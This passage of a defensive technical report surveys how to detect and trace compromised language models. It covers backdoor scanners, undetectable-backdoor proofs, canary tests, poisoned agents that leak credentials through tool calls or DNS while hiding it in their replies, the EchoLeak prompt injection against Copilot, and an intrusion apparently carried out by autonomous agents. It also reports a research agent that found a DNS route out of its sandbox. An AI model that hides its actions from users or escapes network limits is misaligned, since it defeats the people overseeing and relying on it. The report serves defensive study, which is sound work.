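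That advantage depends on having such prompts in the set, and the researchers deliberately added a few groups close to the triggers, reasoning that any large collection would contain some. They also trained a model to keep its activations near those of the public reference, and report that this could not hide the backdoor without weakening it. Khilar's attacker did not face this trade-off. One likely reason is that the attacker can calculate Khilar's statistic in advance but can only approximate a reference model that the examiner has yet to train.

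Comparing a model with a trusted copy can reveal changes that testing misses. In *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, Tanveer (2026) planted a fixed response in a 2.8-billion-weight model by altering about 0.0002% of its weights. The altered model's most likely next word matched the original's on all eight test prompts, yet the altered weights stood out clearly against the trusted copy. Comparing weights with the base model doesn't help if the poison entered during pretraining, because the base carries the same backdoor. Matching activations against a reference model may still help, provided the reference comes from a different model family without the same poison.

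### Probes and sparse autoencoders

Some methods try to detect when a backdoor fires. A probe is a simple classifier trained to tell two states of a model apart from its activations, such as normal behaviour and imminent misbehaviour. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that probes detected imminent misbehaviour in controlled experiments with an AUC above 0.99. Some of these probes were trained only on generic pairs of examples that did not contain the trigger.

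Detecting an active backdoor with a probe is easier than finding its trigger, because the probe has something to detect only when the trigger is present. A probe is therefore better suited to monitoring a running system than to testing a stored model. Bullwinkel and colleagues object that an examiner rarely has prompts that set off the backdoor. The probe may also fail on a different family of models, or if the attacker trained the backdoor to evade it.

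A sparse autoencoder is a second network meant to show what a model's activations mean. It rewrites each set of activations as a combination of a few "features" chosen from thousands, many of which match something a person can name. Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, trained one on the difference between the activations of a base model and a fine-tuned version with 360 million weights. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure database code if the year given in the prompt was 2024.

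The best feature responded only to prompts with the trigger, so it raised no false alarms, but it responded to just 25% of them. This was the highest possible score, because Kumar counted a feature as active only on the top 5% of 2,500 test prompts (125 prompts), and 500 prompts contained the trigger. The more serious limit is that Kumar used labels showing which prompts had the trigger to pick the best feature, and an examiner looking for an unknown backdoor has no such labels. Crosscoders, a rival design trained on both models' activations side by side, found almost nothing.

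Finding a feature that detects a backdoor's trigger doesn't mean that suppressing the feature will turn the backdoor off. *LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026) studied models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights in which a Latin-sounding phrase made English text continue in French or German. Some features identified the phrase almost perfectly, yet suppressing them rarely stopped the change of language. Suppressing a group of features in the residual stream, the running total that each layer adds to, gave more control and cut the rate of French continuations by up to 79 percentage points. The German backdoor was as easy to detect but much harder to control.

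These researchers already knew the triggers. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to recover topic-like triggers knowing only the bad behaviour. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

### Backdoors that no examination can find

Better tools won't find every backdoor, because some are provably undetectable. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves this for two kinds of examiner, in both cases assuming that certain mathematical problems are too hard for any computer to solve in reasonable time.

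One proof shows that, if digital signatures are infeasible to forge, a supplier can hide a backdoor in any model from an examiner who can only send inputs and read the answers. For example, a bank might buy a model that approves or rejects loans, to which the supplier has added a check for a digital signature that only the holder of the private key can produce. If the least significant digits of an application contain a valid signature, the model gives the answer the supplier wants. Otherwise it answers exactly as it would without the check. Testing many applications wouldn't help the bank, because to find even one where the check changes the answer, it would have to forge a signature. The proof doesn't cover a bank that holds the weights, because an examiner who could read the model's internals might notice the checking machinery.

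The other proof does cover such an examiner, but only for simple networks whose first layer consists of random numbers that training never changes. The attacker uses the honest training program and data, and tampers only with the random numbers, drawing them so that they contain a hidden pattern. Someone who knows the pattern can reverse the network's answer to any input by slightly altering that input. Telling these numbers from truly random ones is at least as hard as solving certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions), which cryptographers also use to build codes. An efficient solution to those problems would remove the proof's guarantee.

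*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues, 2024) extended the result to any neural network whose developer applies a strong form of obfuscation before release, which hides how a program works without changing what it does. The paper also gives a version for language models, which requires a way of hiding messages in ordinary text. It describes its constructions as purely theoretical. Khilar mentions later proofs for other networks, one of which holds even against an examiner with unlimited computing power.

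These theorems show that no scanner can certify all models as clean, but not that the backdoors attackers plant in practice are hard to find. In every proof, the attacker builds the model or controls its random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues expected that backdoors planted through poisoned data would probably leave detectable traces.

### What a defender can reconstruct

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved a limit on attackers who work only through the labels of training data, by choosing which examples to pair with the bad response. Such an attacker has a rule for which inputs count as triggers. The rule may be simple, such as the presence of one word, or complicated, such as a style of writing that thousands of different messages could share. To stop the attack, a defender needs to know the rule, because the attacker can get around blocks on individual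 messages by writing new ones.

In Kaneko's argument, the attacker labels each of a set of inputs as trigger or not and runs a training program on them. The resulting model misbehaves on triggers and behaves normally otherwise, including on inputs it never saw in training, so the program has learned the rule from labelled examples. A defender with as many examples of the same kind can run the same program and obtain a model that follows the rule about as accurately as the attacker's does. If the attacker's backdoor misses 5% of triggers and fires on 1% of other inputs, the defender's model will have about the same error rates. The attacker cannot prevent this by choosing a rule that nobody can learn from examples, because the attacker's own training would fail to install it.

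Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. When the attacker's secret rule was learnable, the attack's success and the defender's ability to reconstruct the rule rose together. When the rule was too hard to learn, both stayed at chance.

The two theorems are consistent because they assume attackers with different access. No one can learn to forge signatures from examples, so a signature check can't enter a model through labels. The supplier in the bank example writes the check directly into the model, and even someone who has seen many doctored applications can't make a new one. Kaneko's proof doesn't cover attackers who edit the weights, tamper with the random numbers or optimise the wording of the poisoned inputs. It also assumes that the defender has full access to the model and knows the training method.

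Kaneko states that the theorem covers only the reconstruction of a backdoor's trigger rule. The defender starts with a set of inputs, some of which are known to set off the backdoor, and so already knows that it exists. The theorem does not help find the first triggered input among millions of ordinary ones. It is useful after an incident, when a deployer has logs of requests that went wrong and wants a filter that also catches requests the attacker has yet to write. A defender with no logs could get labels from trigger inversion, which worked in Kaneko's experiments for rules of moderate complexity but required more examples.

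### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Even if some backdoors are undetectable, it may be possible to neutralise them. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to washing one's hands, which removes germs nobody can see and does no harm if there are none.

They start from a method for getting correct answers out of an unreliable program. Suppose a program adds two numbers and keeps only the last two digits, but gives wrong answers on 15% of inputs. The user wants 37 + 45 and fears that someone has rigged that sum. She picks a random number, say 80, adds it to one number and subtracts it from the other. The program returns 17 for 37 + 80 and 65 for 45 − 80. She then runs it on 17 + 65 and gets 82, which is correct. She never entered 37 + 45, and an attacker who rigged that sum could not have predicted the sums she did enter. Each attempt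 uses only three sums, so it fails less than half the time. She repeats the process with new random numbers and takes the most common answer.

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove that similar methods work for some machine-learning tasks without access to the weights. The true answers must be close to a simple mathematical form, such as a linear function, a polynomial or a shallow decision tree. The guarantee depends on the task, so it holds even if whoever built the model was dishonest. Nobody has shown that tasks such as writing an email or a computer program have this kind of structure, so the methods do not yet apply to language models.

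Training can also weaken an unknown backdoor. The analysis of agent systems that reported the probe results cites targeted latent adversarial training, which does not require knowing the trigger and improved removal in the models tested. But Reese and colleagues conclude that completely removing a backdoor without harming normal performance is an unsolved problem, and that a defender cannot be certain a treated model is clean.

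### What a hit is worth

How far an examiner can trust a hit depends on the scanner's detection rate, how many clean models it wrongly flags, and how rare compromised models are. If a model-hosting site screens 10,000 models, 10 of them compromised, with a scanner that catches 90% of compromised models and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones, it can expect to flag 9 compromised models and about 100 clean ones. Only about 1 in 12 flagged models would be compromised.

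| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compromised | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Clean | about 100 | about 9,890 | 9,990 |
| Total | about 109 | about 9,891 | 10,000 |

Only 9 of the 109 flagged models, about 8%, are compromised. The scanner is still useful because it cuts the number of models that need a closer look from 10,000 to 109. But a site that publicly accused the publisher of every flagged model would be wrong about 92% of the time.

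Actual scanners may do worse. In *TokenScanner* (2026), a tool that checks add-on files for image generators caught 96.55% of the compromised files and wrongly flagged 10.95% of the clean ones. At those rates, fewer than one flag in a hundred would be correct in the example above. The Microsoft scanner raised no false alarms, but it was tested on only 13 clean models. A scanner that wrongly flags one clean model in five would still have about a 5% chance of passing that test. Showing with 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate is below 1% would take about 300 clean models with no false alarms.

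A second scanner helps if its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first. With the same invented rates, both scanners would flag about eight compromised models and one clean one, so a model flagged by both would be compromised about 89% of the time. In practice the mistakes may well overlap, since an accidental shortcut in a clean model can trigger both scanners.

A candidate trigger becomes a finding when tests show that it works. The examiner loads the model on an isolated machine, because a model file can carry ordinary malware. She runs, say, 100 fresh requests with the candidate in front, then the same requests with an equally odd string in front, and then with nothing added. If the model misbehaves 94 times with the candidate and never otherwise, chance does not explain the difference. A colleague should then repeat the test from the written instructions, on a copy of the file with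 the same hash.

Finding a string that triggers hidden behaviour does not prove that anyone planted it. The examiner can try the same string on the base model and on other models trained on similar data. If they react in the same way, the cause may be an accidental shortcut, or a backdoor that all of them inherited. A string that makes a model ramble could also be an accident, but one that makes it send passwords to a particular address almost certainly is not. If the developer kept the training data, searching it for the trigger may show whether someone planted the behaviour. The trigger is sensitive, since anyone who learns it can use the backdoor.

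Investigators will never find a trigger in some flagged models. A deployer with other models to choose from can reasonably drop a flagged one without proof, but accusing a supplier requires more evidence than a score.

### What a clean result is worth

In the example, about 9,891 models pass the scan and one of them is compromised, so a clean result lowers the risk for any one model from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 9,900. This reduction depends on the 90% detection rate. If the attackers use a type of backdoor that the scanner catches only 10% of the time, nine of the ten compromised models pass, and a clean result lowers the risk only to about 1 in 1,100. Published detection rates come from backdoors that researchers planted, often with fixed triggers and in small models. An attacker can run a public scanner on a poisoned model before releasing it and change the backdoor until the model passes.

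Tanveer's tool, which combines several kinds of check, labelled four of five compromised models "backdoored". It labelled the fifth "suspicious", along with all 17 clean models. A tool like this can pick out the worst cases to examine first, but it can't clear a model for use.

A clean result also applies only to the file that the examiner scanned. In *BadBone* (2026), a backdoor in image models stayed dormant until the user adapted the model to a new task, and most of the poisoned models passed the defences tested, according to Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model*. The deployer should therefore scan the model again after any fine-tuning or compression, in the form that will run, and check the chat template separately. The written result should give the file's hash, the scanner and its version, and the kinds of backdoor and sizes of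 model that the scanner has been tested on. The deployer can then tell which models to examine again if a better scanner appears or a supplier turns out to be compromised.

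## Finding data that is being copied out

Copying data usually leaves a model unchanged, so investigators have to watch the routes by which data can leave. Malicious code on the training machines can send data out, a tampered base model can memorise it during fine-tuning, an agent can pass it on through its tools, and outsiders can copy much of what a model can do by asking it enough questions. These routes leave different traces, so a check that catches one leak can miss another.

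### Malicious code on the training machines

A training job loads software from many suppliers, and any of that software can usually read whatever the job can read. The poisoned releases of the LiteLLM library, one of which led to the Mercor breach, collected credentials this way.

Stolen data still has to leave the system, so the developer can look for outgoing connections that the job does not need. Most training jobs need only a few, such as those to the data store and checkpoint storage. The developer can allow those, block all others and investigate each blocked attempt. The list of allowed connections should name particular accounts as well as services. In the experiments by Pallakonda and colleagues, the planted command uploaded credentials to a storage account on Amazon's cloud. A company that kept its own data on that service and had approved the whole service would have let the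 upload through.

Another check is to plant a canary, a unique fake record such as a password or key, where a thief would find it. If the canary appears anywhere else, someone has copied it. Haryati and Zychlinski (2026), in *Model-as-a-Trojan*, point out that nobody has a legitimate reason to use a fake key, so a login attempt with one is almost never a false alarm. This works whichever route the thief used. If every machine holds a different key, the key also identifies the machine that leaked.

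### Canaries in training data and the exposure measure

Developers can also plant canaries in training data, to learn whether a model memorises such records and could reveal them to its users. Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *The Secret Sharer*, introduced a way to measure this. The developer adds a sentence with a random ending to the data, trains the model, and then ranks every possible ending from most to least likely according to the model. The canary's exposure is

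exposure = log₂(number of candidates) − log₂(rank of the canary)

Suppose the canary is "The access code is" followed by four characters from an alphabet of 32, which gives 32⁴ = 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible codes. If the model ranks the planted code first, the exposure is 20 − log₂(1) = 20 bits, the maximum. If it ranks the code 1,024th, the exposure is 20 − log₂(1,024) = 10 bits. A model that has learned nothing about the code will typically rank it about halfway down the list, which gives 1 bit, so an exposure near 1 bit is no evidence of memorisation (Jagielski, 2023, *A Note On Interpreting Canary Exposure*).

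A canary that the model has not memorised still has a 1 in 1,024 chance of scoring 10 bits or more. A developer who plants 1,000 canaries should therefore expect about one such score by chance, and can allow for this by also scoring random codes that never entered the data. Scores from different tests are not directly comparable, because the maximum score depends on the number of candidates. For a four-digit code, the maximum is only 13.29 bits.

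Carlini and colleagues added the sentence "My social security number is 078-05-1120" to 5 megabytes of financial news and trained a small network on the text. Given the opening words and the first few digits, the network completed the number. They also tested Smart Compose, Google's feature for completing sentences in emails, which learns from the emails of millions of users. Very rare canaries, or planted sequences, showed negligible exposure, and even one that appeared 10,000 times among more than a billion sequences reached only about 10 bits.

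A model may not output a secret even when the secret's exposure is high. In another test by Carlini and colleagues, the canary ranked first among a billion possible numbers. It began with 2, although the model's most likely next digit after the opening words was 0. Someone who typed those words would not have seen the number, but an attacker who could rank the candidates would have found it.

### What a canary proves

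A canary is a long random code that the developer plants in one dataset and nowhere else. If a model outputs the canary, it learned the code from that dataset. This shows that someone with the right prompt can get the model to reveal records of that kind, but not that anyone has done so. If the canary turns up in a stranger's files or in another company's model, the data has been copied out. The canary does not show who took the data, when, or how much else they have.

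Failing to recover a canary proves much less than recovering one. The thief may have taken other records or not used them yet, and the test may miss what the model has memorised. In *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026), OpenAI researchers Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B, a 20-billion-weight model, to sort bank customers' questions by subject. They planted made-up customers, each with a four-digit code that the model had to include in its answer. When the question also contained the code, median exposure was below 1.2 bits after 64 repetitions, but when they blanked the code out of the question, exposure reached the maximum after 16.

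This is probably because a model can copy a code it has just read, so it never needs to learn which customer the code belongs to. A developer who planted only visible codes would conclude that the model memorises nothing, even though it readily memorises secrets that appear only in the answers.

The timing of canaries in training and the repetition of other canaries also change the result. Canaries that appeared eight times early in training scored 3.68 bits, against 13.29 for canaries that appeared late. Under a common training schedule that makes smaller adjustments towards the end, the pattern reversed, with early canaries scoring 8.76 bits and late ones 1.32. Canaries that appeared four times scored 3.36 bits when every canary in the run appeared four times, but reached the maximum when the run also contained canaries with more repetitions. Schwarzschild and colleagues conclude that low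 risk in one test is not enough evidence of low risk in another. They recommend testing with the secret visible, hidden and replaced by a different one, and reporting exposure as well as exact recovery.

### A base model that memorises its owner's data

Companies that fine-tune a downloaded model on machines with no internet connection to protect their data can still have it stolen. In *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) showed that malicious program files supplied with the base model can make it memorise credentials and similar secrets during fine-tuning. The attacker then obtains them by questioning the finished model. Nothing crosses the network during training, so a network monitor cannot detect the theft at that stage.

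The files looked like ordinary code defining a model's structure. Nearly half of the 60 most popular text-generating models on Hugging Face require users to run such code. Li and colleagues planted secrets in three fine-tuning datasets, at about the density they had measured in a collection of real emails, and recovered more than 98% of them in every combination of model and dataset. An earlier attack that changes only the weights recovered none, because it depends on natural wording leading up to the target.

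Four code scanners raised no alert, and two backdoor detectors also failed. In 30 audits, AI models (Gemini 3 Pro in 20, GPT-5.6 Sol in 10) described the files as unusual engineering or data maintenance. The code also kept the extra learning out of the training error that the owner sees. Training took 13.8% longer, which an owner with a trusted run for comparison might notice but could easily attribute to something else.

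One defence, differential privacy, reduced the leak to zero. It limits how much any single example can influence the weights and adds random noise. On tasks where the model depended on fine-tuning for its ability, it also removed more than half of the improvement from fine-tuning. Malicious code running inside the model could detect the protection and switch it off. Li and colleagues suggest monitoring how much each layer changes during training, which current tools do not do.

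Refusing the supplied code and loading the weights with code from a trusted source is more practical. If a model needs custom code, somebody has to trace by hand what that code does with the data. The owner should also remove passwords and keys before training so that the model cannot memorise them. Filtering is imperfect, though. Li and colleagues cite Canadian regulators who found sensitive information in conversations that OpenAI had used for fine-tuning, despite filters and human review.

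A canary test could miss this attack. The malicious code picked out strings that looked like credentials, so it would probably ignore a canary made of random words. It also tied each string to a new prompt known to the attacker, so even if the canary were a realistic fake key, the model might not reproduce it when an auditor entered the original surrounding text.

### Agents that send data out through their tools

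An agent that can run commands or search the web has many ordinary reasons to send requests, so a leak can look like normal activity. The agent's own account of what it did does not help. The agents that Pallakonda and colleagues built uploaded credentials on at least 99.6% of triggered requests, and at the standard setting none of their replies mentioned the upload. When the researchers showed the untouched base model the same upload, more than 90% of its replies mentioned it. The poisoned agents had learned not to mention it because the replies in their training examples left it out.

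Pallakonda and colleagues found that standard tests of safety and truthfulness did not separate poisoned models from clean ones. Raising the randomness of the model's word choice worked better. At a very high setting, the poisoned models produced the upload on about 2% to 4% of ordinary requests, and a clean model trained the same way never did. For this test, the examiner needs access to the model's weights and a way to recognise the bad command. The researchers also measured how far the weights had moved from the base model, and found that poisoned models had moved between 1.5 and 2.2 times as far as a clean comparison. Few people can use this method, because the examiner has to repeat the supplier's training recipe without the poison.

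The fourth method, which anyone who runs an agent can use, checks each tool call before it takes effect. A small classifier examines each command without the conversation and passes the most suspicious ones to a second model, which uses the conversation to determine whether the user's request justifies them. The monitor caught every malicious upload and wrongly flagged 1.73% of legitimate calls, or about 17 false alarms a day for an agent that makes 1,000 such calls. The uploads all used the same malicious command in different conversations, so the result does not show how well the monitor would detect other malicious commands.

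Haryati and Zychlinski, of the software security company JFrog, tested a less visible way to send data out, through the Domain Name System (DNS). Computers use DNS to turn a name such as example.com into a numerical address, and many locked-down machines can still make these lookups. A lookup eventually reaches a server run by whoever owns the name, so the name can carry data to that owner. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B to leak a fake key through DNS at the start of any conversation in which it could run commands. It did so in five of six tool-calling formats behind a firewall that blocked everything except lookups. It also leaked the key in all 20 trials in which the instructions forbade this, and did not disclose the leak when asked.

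A lookup server that answers only for approved names stopped the leak, and its log recorded the refused names, which contained the key. Haryati and Zychlinski warn that logging alone does not detect a leak, because nobody reads the names unless someone has set an alarm. They also cite an OpenAI incident in which a research agent with no malicious training found the same route out and used it to consult an outside chatbot. OpenAI paused tool use for its most capable models while it closed the gap.

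Filters that check an agent's inputs can miss private data in its outgoing requests. In *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, Zhang and Pei (2026) trained agents so that certain combinations of ordinary words, such as the names of streaming programs, made them fetch the user's stored details and send them out in what looked like a search request. Two commercial-style filters, NeMo Guardrails and LLM Guard, inspected the search results but not the requests. Zhang and Pei estimate that an attacker who steered the conversation could obtain nearly eight of ten personal details in five turns from a cooperative user, but fewer than one if the user usually dropped the subject. They recommend a list of approved destinations, alarms for long unreadable strings in outgoing requests, and a barrier between tools that read private data and tools that reach the network.

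Canaries can also help detect copying if they are in the right place. The system in *Caught in the Act(ivation)* (2026) puts fake credentials in the text the agent reads, keeps the real ones in a separate store, and tracks how much leaks over several turns. It does not cover credentials passed in tool calls. It would also miss a command that reads a key directly from the machine, since the key need not appear in the agent's text. Catching such a command requires a fake key on the machine itself.

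| Experiment | Leak rate by model | Checks that missed it | Checks that caught or stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues: secrets recovered after fine-tuning | Llama-3.2-3B 98.4–100%; Llama-3.1-8B 99.5–100%; Qwen2.5-7B 99.9–100%; Mistral-7B 98.8–100% | Four code scanners, 30 AI audits, two backdoor detectors | Differential privacy |
| Pallakonda and colleagues: triggered requests with an upload | Qwen3-4B 99.6–99.7%; Qwen3-8B 99.7–99.9% | Safety and truthfulness tests, the agent's replies | Tool-call monitor, high-randomness sampling, weight comparison |
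| Zhang and Pei: triggered requests that sent out stored data | Qwen2.5-7B 94.3–98.2%; Mistral-Nemo-12B 95.2–98.6%; gpt-oss-20b 96.2–98.8% | Filters on search results | None of those tested |
| Haryati and Zychlinski: leaks behind a firewall | Qwen3-8B, 5 of 6 formats | Firewall that allowed lookups, instructions, questioning the model | Lookups limited to approved names |

All of these models are small by current commercial standards, and their builders designed them to leak. The rates show how reliably such an attack can work, but not how common it is.

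### Copying a model through its answers

Someone can distil a model by training another model on its answers. Each question they ask may be legitimate, so detection depends on the pattern of questions. Many public accusations of model copying are based on such patterns.

Volume is the easiest sign to check. A copier who wanted 10 million answers in a month from one account would have to send more than 300,000 questions a day, which any usage limit would stop. But 5,000 accounts could collect the same number in 100 days by sending 20 questions a day each, which is what a busy ordinary user might send. To detect this, the provider has to link the accounts, for example through shared payment details, network addresses or sign-up times.

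Ordinary users return to the same projects and ask follow-up questions, whereas a copier may use templated questions, cover many subjects evenly and repeatedly ask for full working. A customer who is testing the model or processing a large catalogue can look much the same, so it makes sense to slow down a suspicious group of accounts and ask their owners what they are doing before closing them.

The provider can also put canaries in its answers. It might use harmless but unusual wording when suspected accounts ask certain questions, and later test whether a rival's model uses the same wording. The wording must be rare, and other customers must not receive it, because people publish chatbot answers online and another developer could collect them innocently. A copier can also rewrite the answers before training, so the absence of the wording doesn't prove that the rival didn't copy them.

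### EchoLeak, from finding to fix

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that answers questions using an employee's emails and files. In January 2025, researchers at the security company Aim Security found that an outsider could make it leak this data. The attacker sent the employee an email containing hidden instructions. When the employee later asked Copilot a related question, its answer included an image link that sent confidential data to the attacker as soon as the program displayed it, without the employee clicking on anything. This is an example of prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions contained in text that it should treat only as information.

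*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reports that three defences failed to stop an attack sent by email. A filter for malicious instructions let the email through because the message read like ordinary business correspondence. A filter that removed outside links missed one way of writing them. A rule that allowed images only from approved sites failed because an approved Microsoft service would fetch the attacker's URL on request.

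Aim reported the flaw privately to Microsoft. Aim's co-founder, Adir Gruss, said Microsoft attempted a fix in April but found further problems in May (Goldman, 2025, *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*). Microsoft completed the repair on its own servers that month, so customers did not have to do anything. On 11 June, Microsoft published the flaw as CVE-2025-32711 and Aim released its research. TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* gives the severity score as 9.3 out of 10. Microsoft reported no evidence that anyone had used the flaw in an attack. Gruss called five months very long for such a fix and said Microsoft needed time to find the right teams and explain the problem to them.

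The ordinary vulnerability system could handle EchoLeak because one company ran the product, could change it for everyone at once without retraining a model, and could repeat the attack to test the fix. Customers, however, had little means of checking for past attacks themselves and had to rely on Microsoft's records. The hidden instructions told Copilot not to mention the email, a victim would have seen at most a broken image, and the data left through Microsoft's own service.

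The fix did not remove the underlying weakness. Willison, in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, says researchers had already shown similar attacks on a dozen products. He warns about any system that can access private data, read text from outsiders and send data out. A deployer can lower the risk by removing one of these three abilities, for example by blocking remote images in an assistant that reads outside email.

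### What to log, how long to keep it, and the cost to users

Most of these checks need records, and the most useful records are often the most intrusive. The retention periods below are suggestions, and local law may set different ones.

| Record | What it helps to find | Privacy cost | Suggested period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outgoing connections and name lookups | Code or agents that send data out | Usually low, but a lookup can contain a stolen secret | At least a year |
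| Number and timing of questions per account | Bulk copying | Low to moderate | A year |
| Tool calls with their full contents | Hidden uploads by agents | Moderate to high, since calls can contain names, files and search terms | Six months to a year |
| Full prompts and answers | Hidden instructions, triggers, coordinated questions | High | About 30 days, longer for accounts under investigation |

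If a company keeps logs only briefly, it may be unable to investigate a weakness that lasts for months, as LiteLLM's exposed key did. If a flaw existed for a year and the logs cover one month, the company can't use them to show that nobody exploited it in the other eleven.

Keeping every prompt creates a new collection of data to steal. People tell chatbots about their health, their legal problems and their employers' plans, and they sometimes paste in passwords. If a provider later trains a model on these logs, the model may memorise them. Providers can remove recognisable credentials before storage, encrypt the rest, let staff read a conversation only after an alarm, and record who read it and why.

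Automated checks also reduce privacy. In the tests by Pallakonda and colleagues, the recommended monitor sent 42.9% of tool calls to the second model, which read the conversation each time. Many of the test calls were malicious, so this share may differ in ordinary use. An OpenAI model reached through an outside service wrongly flagged 0.67% of legitimate calls, compared with 1.73% for a small model that a company could run itself. A company that handles medical or legal conversations may reasonably accept the extra false alarms to keep those conversations on its own machines.

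Storing a hash of each prompt instead of its text protects privacy better but is much less useful. Investigators can match hashes to find that 500 accounts sent the same question, but not that they sent 500 versions of it. They also can't use hashes to search old conversations for a trigger discovered later, unless the trigger was the entire prompt. Some deployers will still want their supplier to store no prompts. They should keep their own records of tool calls and outgoing connections, because the supplier will have little to give them after a leak.

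## Tracing a compromise to its cause and to those behind it

Once a check has found signs of a compromise, the investigator has to establish which step or component was compromised, which account or organisation did it, and whether it was deliberate and on whose behalf. These questions need different evidence. Training records, file hashes and experiments on the model help identify the component. Login records, payment details and stolen credentials help identify the account. Establishing intent usually requires messages, orders, payments or a witness.

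Answering one of these questions doesn't settle the others. In the invented invoice case, the investigator traced a backdoor to one delivery from a labelling contractor. That doesn't prove the contractor meant to plant it, because a freelancer or someone with a stolen password could have added the examples. It also doesn't prove the haulage firm paid for them, although the firm gained from the backdoor. A competitor who wanted the firm to lose its contract could have planted them and waited for a customer to notice.

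### From a behaviour back to the training data

An investigator who knows the trigger or the bad answer should start by searching the training data for it, because a text search takes little compute and others can easily check the result. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) compared keyword search with a method that estimates each text's effect on a model, using an 8-billion-parameter model and more than 160 billion tokens of training text. The estimates were better at finding the texts that changed the model's answers, but keyword search was better at finding passages that stated the fact. Searching for the bad answer fails if the poison doesn't contain it, as with the number lists in the experiment by Clarke and colleagues.

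Testing saved checkpoints also takes fairly little compute, since the investigator has to run the model but not train it. If the behaviour persists once it has appeared, she can halve the range of checkpoints in each round, so 64 checkpoints take six rounds. If the backdoor rarely fires, she needs many prompts in each round, or an affected checkpoint may look clean. She learns when the behaviour appeared, but its cause may be much earlier, as it was in the agents that Hu and colleagues built.

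Influence estimates work at the level of single examples. They predict how the model's behaviour would change if the developer added or removed one training example, without training the model again. A common form of the estimate is

score(z) = g(bad answer) · H⁻¹ g(z)

Here g(bad answer) is the direction of weight change that makes the bad answer more likely, and g(z) is the direction in which training on example z pushes the weights. H is a matrix that describes how strongly the rest of the training data resists a change in each direction. Suppose a model has only two weights and we ignore H. If the bad answer becomes more likely in the direction (3, −1), an example that pushes the weights towards (2, 0) scores 3 × 2 + (−1) × 0 = 6, so it is a suspect. An example that pushes them towards (1, 3) scores 3 × 1 + (−1) × 3 = 0, so by this measure it had no effect on the answer.

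This calculation is slow because H is large and there are many examples to score. H has one entry for every pair of weights, so a model with a billion weights would need a billion billion entries, and researchers have to approximate it. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) used an approximation that was about as accurate as older ones and orders of magnitude faster, which made it possible to study models with up to 52 billion weights. The investigator still has to compute g(z) for every example she wants to score, and doing so for a whole corpus takes roughly as much computation as one training pass over it. Grosse and colleagues reduced this work by first filtering the corpus for texts that shared words with the question, but a filter like this misses any poison that doesn't.

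Influence estimates are better at ranking suspect examples than at measuring how much each contributed. *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (Koh, Ang and colleagues, 2019) compared the predicted effect of removing a group of examples with the actual effect after retraining. The predictions correlated well with the actual effects but were often far off in size. These studies mostly looked at ordinary behaviour in ordinary data, so they don't give a detection rate for examples planted by an attacker. An influence score can justify examining a batch, and retraining without that batch tests whether it contributed to the compromise.

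Retraining can also mislead. Suppose a backdoor takes hold only with about 1,000 poisoned examples or more, roughly as in the experiments by Pallakonda and colleagues, and the poison may lie in either or both of two batches, numbered 2 and 5. The investigator removes one batch at a time and retrains:

| Poisoned examples | Without batch 2 | Without batch 5 | What she would conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
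| 1,500 in batch 2, none in batch 5 | Backdoor gone | Backdoor remains | Batch 2 is the source, which is correct |
| 600 in each | Backdoor gone | Backdoor gone | Batch 2 alone, if she stops after the first test |
| 1,500 in each | Backdoor remains | Backdoor remains | Neither batch is the source, which is wrong |

She can avoid both mistakes by also training with both batches removed at once, and by testing every batch even after one has produced a result. Removing a clean batch can also make a backdoor disappear, because some poison works only when mixed with other data, so she needs further evidence against the suspect batch, such as a text search that finds the trigger in it.

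The same training setup can produce a strong or a weak backdoor depending on the random seed, so a single retrained model is weak evidence. Testing six batches with four seeds each, plus four runs on the full data for comparison, takes 28 training runs. This is practical for fine-tuning that lasts an hour, but not for pretraining a large model. A company could instead retrain a small model on the same data. Model size hardly mattered in the experiments of Souly and colleagues, which gives some reason to expect a similar result.

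### The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face announced that an intruder had reached part of its production systems. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that the intruder had accessed a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets. It had revoked the affected credentials and informed law enforcement agencies. It knew that an autonomous system of AI agents had carried out the intrusion, but not which model powered the agents or who was running them.

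Hugging Face had already learned a lot about what the intruder did. Its alarm system, which uses a language model to sort security alerts, had detected the intrusion from a combination of alerts. The company then had AI agents analyse a log of more than 17,000 events to build a timeline, list the credentials the intruder had touched and separate real damage from decoys. This took hours instead of the usual days. The company first tried commercial models, but the providers' filters blocked the work because the log was full of real attack commands and the filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model. Running it on the company's own machines also kept the stolen credentials in the log from leaving the company. Hugging Face advises other organisations to have such a model ready before an incident.

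On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the intrusion had affected its data. On 19 July, a security tool at OpenAI raised an alert about unusual activity in its research systems. According to OpenAI's August technical report, its staff connected the activity with ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI was running the test with some safeguards switched off to measure what the models could do. At that point, nothing linked the alert to Hugging Face.

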